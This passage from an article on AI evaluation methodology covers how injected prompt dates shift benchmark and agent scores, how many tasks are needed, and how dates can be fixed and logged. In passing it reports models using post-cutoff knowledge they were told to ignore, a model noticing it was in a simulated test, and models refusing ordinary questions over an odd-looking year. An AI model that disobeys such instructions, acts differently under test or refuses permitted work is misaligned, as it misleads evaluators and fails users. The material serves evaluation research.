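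standard error = (standard deviation of the task differences) / √(number of tasks).

Five trials on each of 50 tasks then count as 50 observations, not 250.

Tasks can also be related, for instance when several share a customer or a policy rule. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each related group as the unit of sampling. Miller gives the example of DROP, a single-turn reading test with 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. For one model, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. The Python library *evalci* (2026) performs these paired and clustered calculations.

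### How many tasks a 3-point effect requires

Miller's sample-size formula becomes simple when each task runs once under each of two dates. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, it is approximately

n = 7.85 × (c − δ²) / δ²,

where c is the churn between the dates, including switches that come from ordinary variation between runs. For a 3-point difference, δ is 0.03:

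| Churn | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 4.3% (median after one day, single-turn) | 367 |
| 6.6% (median between plausible dates, single-turn) | 568 |
| 10% | 864 |
| 20% | 1,736 |
| 32% (as for an agent with an 80% chance on every task) | 2,783 |

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, which corresponds to a churn of about 11%. One trial per date on the 50 airline tasks could reliably detect only differences of 9 points or more, even at 6.6% churn.

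Repeated trials help by averaging out the run term. Take the agent from the earlier example, with 24% of results switching between dates and 20% between trials under the same date:

| Trials per task and date | Tasks needed | Total trials per date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,085 | 2,085 |
| 5 | 690 | 3,450 |
| 20 | 428 | 8,560 |
| Unlimited | 341 | Unlimited |

New tasks are a better use of a fixed budget than repeated trials, as Mustahsan and colleagues also show. Adding a task reduces the error from every source of variation that differs between tasks, whereas adding a trial reduces only the error from variation between runs of the same task. Repeats become useful when the benchmark has no more tasks to add. A few are always worth running, though, because an evaluator can't measure the variation between runs without them.

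With 50 tasks, no number of trials would be enough to show a 3-point effect on new airline tasks. To show the effect on the existing 50 tasks, this agent would need 35 trials per task under each date, or 3,500 in total, and a less consistent agent would need more. The τ²-bench ablation used slightly more trials, 3,750, but divided them among 15 settings.

These figures apply to a comparison of two chosen dates. Estimating how much dates matter in general requires many dates. The estimated standard deviation of the date effects is uncertain by about 35% with five dates and about 10% with 50.

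### Searching hundreds of variants

Evaluators sometimes want to know how badly an agent could do on the worst version of a prompt, but testing every version in full takes a lot of compute. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which looks for the best and worst formats of a single-turn prompt without testing every format in full.

FormatSpread starts with rules that generate equivalent formats by changing separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. In one classification task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 4% to 83%.

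The method then uses Thompson sampling to choose which formats to test. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, which is wide at first and narrows as results arrive. At every step, it draws one value from each distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on another 20 questions. Promising formats therefore get more tests, while formats with few results are still tested occasionally. Half of the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst.

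Sclar and colleagues tested Thompson sampling on 320 prompt formats, with 1,000 questions per task. Testing every format on every question would take 320,000 answers per task. With 51,200 answers, Thompson sampling estimated the gap between the best and worst formats to within 1 point of the true value, compared with 4 points when every format got an equal share of the questions.

Trying to improve a format through a series of small edits would probably have failed, because the effect of one edit didn't help predict the effect of the next. When the team made two small edits in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about 33% of cases, which is the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order. The gradient-guided search for damaging dates could avoid blind trial and error because it had access to the model's internal calculations.

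The best and worst results of any search are partly luck, so the evaluator should retest the selected versions on new questions. The extremes may also matter less than the typical result. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of scores. It combines information across prompts and questions, so each prompt needs only a few answers. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution over 100 prompt templates using only as many answers as it would take to test two templates fully. This may work less well for dates, because if a date mostly changes individual answers unpredictably, results from other dates give little information about those changes.

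These methods become very expensive with agents. Suppose dates shift an agent's long-run score with a standard deviation of 1 point, while scores from single runs of 50 tasks vary with a standard deviation of 4.5 points for any given date. The date would explain about 5% of the variance in single-run scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a standard formula for the reliability of an average over several runs, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences. Under this formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 80 full runs of the benchmark for every date. An evaluator could instead screen many dates by checking only the agent's first action, then run full trials on the few dates that change it. This screen would miss dates whose effect appears later in a task.

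### Fake dates and hindsight

Economists sometimes change a date to find out what information a model has. They test a forecasting method by applying it to past years and comparing its forecasts with what happened. A language model's training data may cover those years, so researchers often tell the model to ignore everything after a cutoff date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, tests whether models follow this instruction.

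The single-turn prompts gave recent US figures for interest rates, growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. In one pair, both prompts told the model not to use knowledge from after May 2002, apart from the figures supplied. The first prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005, and its figures were the real ones for that time. The second gave the same figures but changed the date to 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should produce the same range of forecasts for both.

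Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, collecting 100 forecasts per prompt from each of Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They compared the full distributions because two sets of forecasts can have the same average and still differ. After a Bonferroni correction, all three models failed for all three economic variables. The models also failed a second test, which moved the cutoff up to the real forecast date.

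The gaps were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the November 2008 figures with their real date, the models usually identified the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than they did with the fake date. In the second test, Qwen3 explained an inflation forecast dated August 2008 by citing the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, most of which had not yet happened.

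An agent that books the wrong flight in the airline test because of the date is reacting to a detail that has no bearing on its task. In the forecasting test, however, the real date is highly informative, because the model can use it to work out which remembered events apply. A changed forecast is therefore evidence that the model used knowledge it should have ignored.

Sensitivity to the date string could produce the same failure, so Eliseev and Seleznev included a control. They set the cutoff close to the models' release and compared only future dates, up to 2035, for which no model could have hindsight. The forecasts still varied somewhat, and some of Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month. For most sets of figures, this variation was much smaller than the gap between real and fake dates. But with figures from February 2025, Qwen3's inflation and growth forecasts varied about as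 much between future dates as between the real date and the fake one, so those gaps are not good evidence of hindsight.

An evaluator can reduce the influence of a surface detail by averaging over many dates, but this would not remove hindsight, which can make a model look better on every past date than it will perform on future ones.

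## Keeping surface details from distorting a score

Evaluators can control the injected date in most open models, but none of the eleven widely used evaluation packages whose code Zahran and colleagues inspected on 28 August 2026 fixed it by default. Five apply the model's chat template by default, four do so if the evaluator turns the option on, and two leave it to the provider's server. Only four save the rendered prompt (the full text the model receives after the template adds its own lines), and none records the date as a separate field in its results.

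Sometimes the date stays fixed by accident. The Open LLM Leaderboard tested Llama 3.2 on 27 September 2024, but the prompts in its logs contain the template's fallback date of 26 July 2024.

The audit mostly covers packages for single-turn tests. It doesn't include the τ²-bench harness or Inspect, the framework behind the Inspect Evals collection, so anyone who runs agents with either one needs to check what the model receives.

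Published papers rarely fill the gap. Zahran and colleagues screened 69 papers from major conferences in 2025 and 2026 and kept the 16 that ran a model whose template inserts the current date. They then noted which details of those runs each paper reports:

| Detail | Papers that report it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Type of graphics processor | 13 |
| Temperature or greedy decoding | 10 |
| Limit on output length | 7 |
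| Value of the random seed | 2 |
| Version of a software library | 2 |
| Date in the prompt | 0 |

The date may not have varied in all 16 papers. Three released code that can render prompts with a fixed date, and another used an old library version that always produces 26 July 2024. A reader could learn this only from the code.

### Removing the date

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the chat template where possible and leaving the rest unchanged, which keeps the prompt the same from day to day.

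Deleting the injected date works for the airline tasks because the policy supplies the time. If a task has no simulated date, the agent may need the injected one, so an evaluator who deletes it should write a fixed date into the task.

Leaving the date out of a prompt also affects which option the model picks when several are nearly equal, so the resulting score is no closer to the model's true ability than a score with an ordinary date. If the finished agent will always have a date in its prompt, a test without one also differs from the conditions its users will have.

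### Fixing the date and logging it

Llama's templates have a setting, date_string, that overrides the date. A user in *Apply chat template function strange behaviour* shows how to set it to 23 January 2025. For templates without such a setting, Zahran and colleagues suggest overriding the rendered system prompt or editing the template. Fixing the date made their single-turn tests exactly repeatable, but an agent's runs would still differ.

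A fixed date makes a score easier to reproduce, but the score still depends on which date the evaluator chose. If every laboratory used 14 July 2026, a model that happened to do badly with that date would score low in every paper. No other date would be fairer to all models, since no date gives consistently good results.

A fixed date also becomes outdated. An agent that is given the date "26 July 2024" and searches today's web will find pages published more than two years after that date. Tasks that use live information need a prompt date close to the day of the run.

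Zahran and colleagues advise evaluators to log the date with every result and report it alongside the random seed and decoding settings. Logging the whole rendered prompt is more useful, because it also shows whether the date is missing or a second date conflicts with it. The logged text has to be the prompt after the template has run. OpenCompass, one of the eleven packages, saves the prompt before that step, so its log looks the same whatever date the model received.

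### Dates that a provider adds

An evaluator can't control a date that the provider's server adds to the prompt. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) gave GPT-5 a system prompt telling it to speak French and asked it for the current date. The model gave the correct date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). It recommends adding a date only for another reference point, such as the user's local date or the day a policy takes effect. *Using GPT-5.6* doesn't mention the date, so developers have to test whether that model has it without being told.

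Adding a tool can change the date a model gives. One developer describes a case in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. On the evening of 13 August 2026 in Bogotá, the developer gave GPT-5.6 Luna the local date and asked what day it was. The model answered correctly. With OpenAI's web search tool attached, it answered 14 August, the date in UTC, although it never ran a search. Attaching the tool had added more than 4,400 tokens to the input. The answer stayed wrong when the developer reworded the system prompt, repeated the local date after the question, or set the tool's time zone.

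This is one user's report of a single-turn test, but someone who compares an agent with and without this tool may also be changing the date the agent believes it is. A search function supplied by the harness itself should avoid the added text.

OpenAI does not appear to offer a way to override the date. Its *Changelog* lists no such option between late May and early November 2026. The closest addition, on 30 October, periodically reminds agents of the current time and is off by default.

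The best remaining option is to run the models side by side on the same days. They then receive the same date if their providers add one, and a change in a shared part of the test, such as the model that plays the customer, affects them all. But the same date may help one model and hurt another, so a careful comparison needs several days, counted in UTC if the provider uses UTC. In Los Angeles, the UTC date changes at 4 or 5 p.m., so a test that starts in the early afternoon may cover two dates.

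### One clock for the whole task

A provider's date causes more trouble when the task has its own simulated date. Andon Labs tests agents in simulated businesses set in the future. Its *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore* quotes reasoning from GPT-5 mini that contrasts the task's date, 10 August 2026, with the system date, 17 September 2025. The reasoning includes the option of asking the user whether to simulate from the later date. Another excerpt contains the comment "the simulation seems simplified".

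Andon Labs considered using the current date in the simulation but decided against it, because it would not have been able to repeat the same test with later models. The excerpts show that the model noticed the conflict, but not whether noticing it made the model do better or worse.

Models respond differently when a simulated date conflicts with the real one. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer told four models to act as if it were 6 February 2026 and then asked each for the date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models gave the simulated date, while GPT-5 mini gave the real one, 12 February. Each model answered only once, so this is only an illustration. But an agent that uses the wrong date could fail a scheduling task it would otherwise complete, and readers could not tell why from the score. Stating in the task which date to use may help, provided every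 model gets the same statement.

Conflicts within the harness are easier to fix. A date can be left unchanged in many places:

| Place | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Policy | The agent counts hours from the wrong day |
| Examples in tool descriptions | The agent copies the wrong year into a tool call |
| Database | A flight that the agent needs is missing or has already left |
| Customer's instructions | The customer asks for a day that is not in the schedule |
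| Computer's clock | An agent with a command line reads the real date |
| Web search | The agent finds pages from after the simulated date |
| Answer key | The grader rejects a correct booking |

The τ²-bench time ablation had at least two of these faults, with old example dates in the tool descriptions and missing flights in task 21. A practical check is to log everything the agent receives in one trial of each task and search the log for dates that don't belong.

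### One date or several?

With 250 runs, an evaluator can run each of the 50 airline tasks five times under one date or once under each of five dates. The second plan averages out date effects that the first leaves in the score.

The earlier example of an agent whose results switch 24% of the time between dates, and 20% of the time between repeated runs, shows how much this can matter. In the variance model, its run term is 0.10 and its date terms add up to 0.02. Assume that a date helps with some tasks and hurts with others, as in the single-turn studies, rather than moving them all together. The squared standard error of the score, as an estimate of the agent's usual score on these tasks over many dates, is then

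five runs under one date: 0.02/50 + 0.10/250 = 0.00080

one run under each of five dates: 0.02/250 + 0.10/250 = 0.00048.

The table gives the square roots in percentage points, along with a compromise between the two plans:

| Plan for 250 runs | Standard error | Measures pass^5 under fixed conditions | Measures variation between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs under one date | 2.8 points | Yes | Yes |
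| One run under each of five dates | 2.2 points | No | No |
| Two runs under one date, one under each of three others | 2.3 points | No | Roughly |

The evaluator would need 25 runs of every task under a single date, or 1,250 in total, to reduce the error to 2.2 points. Even unlimited runs under that date would leave an error of 2.0 points.

Using several dates also makes it easier to tell two models apart. The earlier assumptions were a true gap of 2 points, run-to-run variation of 1.5 points and a surface effect of 1 point. Under these assumptions, the weaker model scores higher 12% of the time when each model is run five times under one date, and 4% of the time when each is run once under each of five dates.

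Choosing a new random date for each run means the results no longer measure pass^5 directly. Suppose an agent always passes a task under half of all dates and passes it 60% of the time under the rest. If five runs share one randomly chosen date, all five succeed 54% of the time on average. If each run has its own randomly chosen date, all five succeed only 33% of the time (0.8^5). The lower figure is closer to what a customer would experience on five different days, but it isn't comparable with a published pass^5.

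A single date is best for reproducing someone else's score, tracing a fault or checking whether a code change broke something. It is also best for measuring pass^k, which assumes the conditions stay the same. Several dates are better for reporting how good an agent is or comparing two models. When resources allow, repeated runs under each of several dates provide both kinds of information.

An evaluator can test an open model with five dates by changing a setting, but if the provider supplies the date, the test has to run on five different days. Consecutive days capture much of the variation, at least in single-turn tests, where moving the date by one day switched about two-thirds as many answers as moving it to a random plausible date. Spreading the runs over months would cover more varied dates but give the provider more time to change the model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on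 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded its understanding of images. An evaluator who ran a visual task before and after the fix could have mistaken the improvement for a date effect.

### What to report

Readers need to see the rendered prompt, the injected and simulated dates, the number of versions tested and how the evaluator chose them. The number of versions matters because, for the agent in the example above, the best of five single runs under different dates would beat its usual score by nearly 6 points on average.

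The error margin should include the variation between versions. Suppose an agent scores 56%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 64% on the 50 tasks under five randomly chosen dates. The average is 60% and the standard deviation is 3.2 points, so the standard error is 3.2/√5, or 1.4 points. With only five scores, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 56% to 64%. This interval reflects both the effect of the date and ordinary variation between runs, while one calculated from five runs under a single date would reflect only the variation between runs.

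This interval applies to these 50 tasks. To generalise to new ones, the evaluator also needs the standard error over tasks. If the tasks' average results have a standard deviation of 40 points, that error is 40/√50, or 5.7 points. Combining the two by adding their squares gives 5.8 points, so the dates barely widen the interval. (The sum is slightly too large because both errors include the variation between runs.)

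The outcomes of safety tests can also depend on the date, so they need the same records.

### Benchmarks that generate their own versions

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agent benchmarks should generate test conditions from adjustable settings instead of using one fixed set. An evaluator could then rename fields, reorder a tool's results or choose how often tools fail, and run each task several times under each condition. They add that newly generated tasks would make it harder for agents to find the answers online.

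For the airline tasks, a generator could take a start date and calculate every other date from it, including those in the policy, the reservations, the tool examples and the answer key. This would prevent some dates from being changed while others are not. But an error in the generator could affect every version, so the evaluator would still have to check that each task can be solved. The report should also include the generator's settings, because nobody else can recreate the test without them.

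Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests at regular intervals to see whether an agent becomes less reliable as the world around it changes. If the date in the prompt isn't controlled, it will also change between rounds, and a falling score could be due to the date instead. Injecting the same set of dates in every round would rule out that explanation.

### Training models to ignore the date

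Changing the test does not make the model less sensitive to irrelevant details. If Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are right that training with one fixed system prompt makes models brittle, training with many different dates might help. Neither of the 2026 date studies tested this. The training would also have to include tasks where the date matters, or the model might learn to ignore the date even when someone asks for a flight tomorrow.

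Dates can affect training too. Zahran and colleagues set up fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) for five models, using the same 64 examples and changing only the injected date. They compared the initial gradient, which determines how training first adjusts the model, with the gradient under the baseline date. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, Llama 3.2 averaged 0.67 under random dates but scored 0.19 under the most disruptive date the team's search found. The other four models had no comparable outlier. The team detected no difference in behaviour after training, but 64 examples may be too few to produce one.

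Training could probably stop a model from refusing ordinary questions because the year looks wrong. It is less likely to eliminate churn, because even a model that had learned to ignore dates would still sometimes give two words nearly equal probability, and a change as small as a different batch size could change which one it picks.
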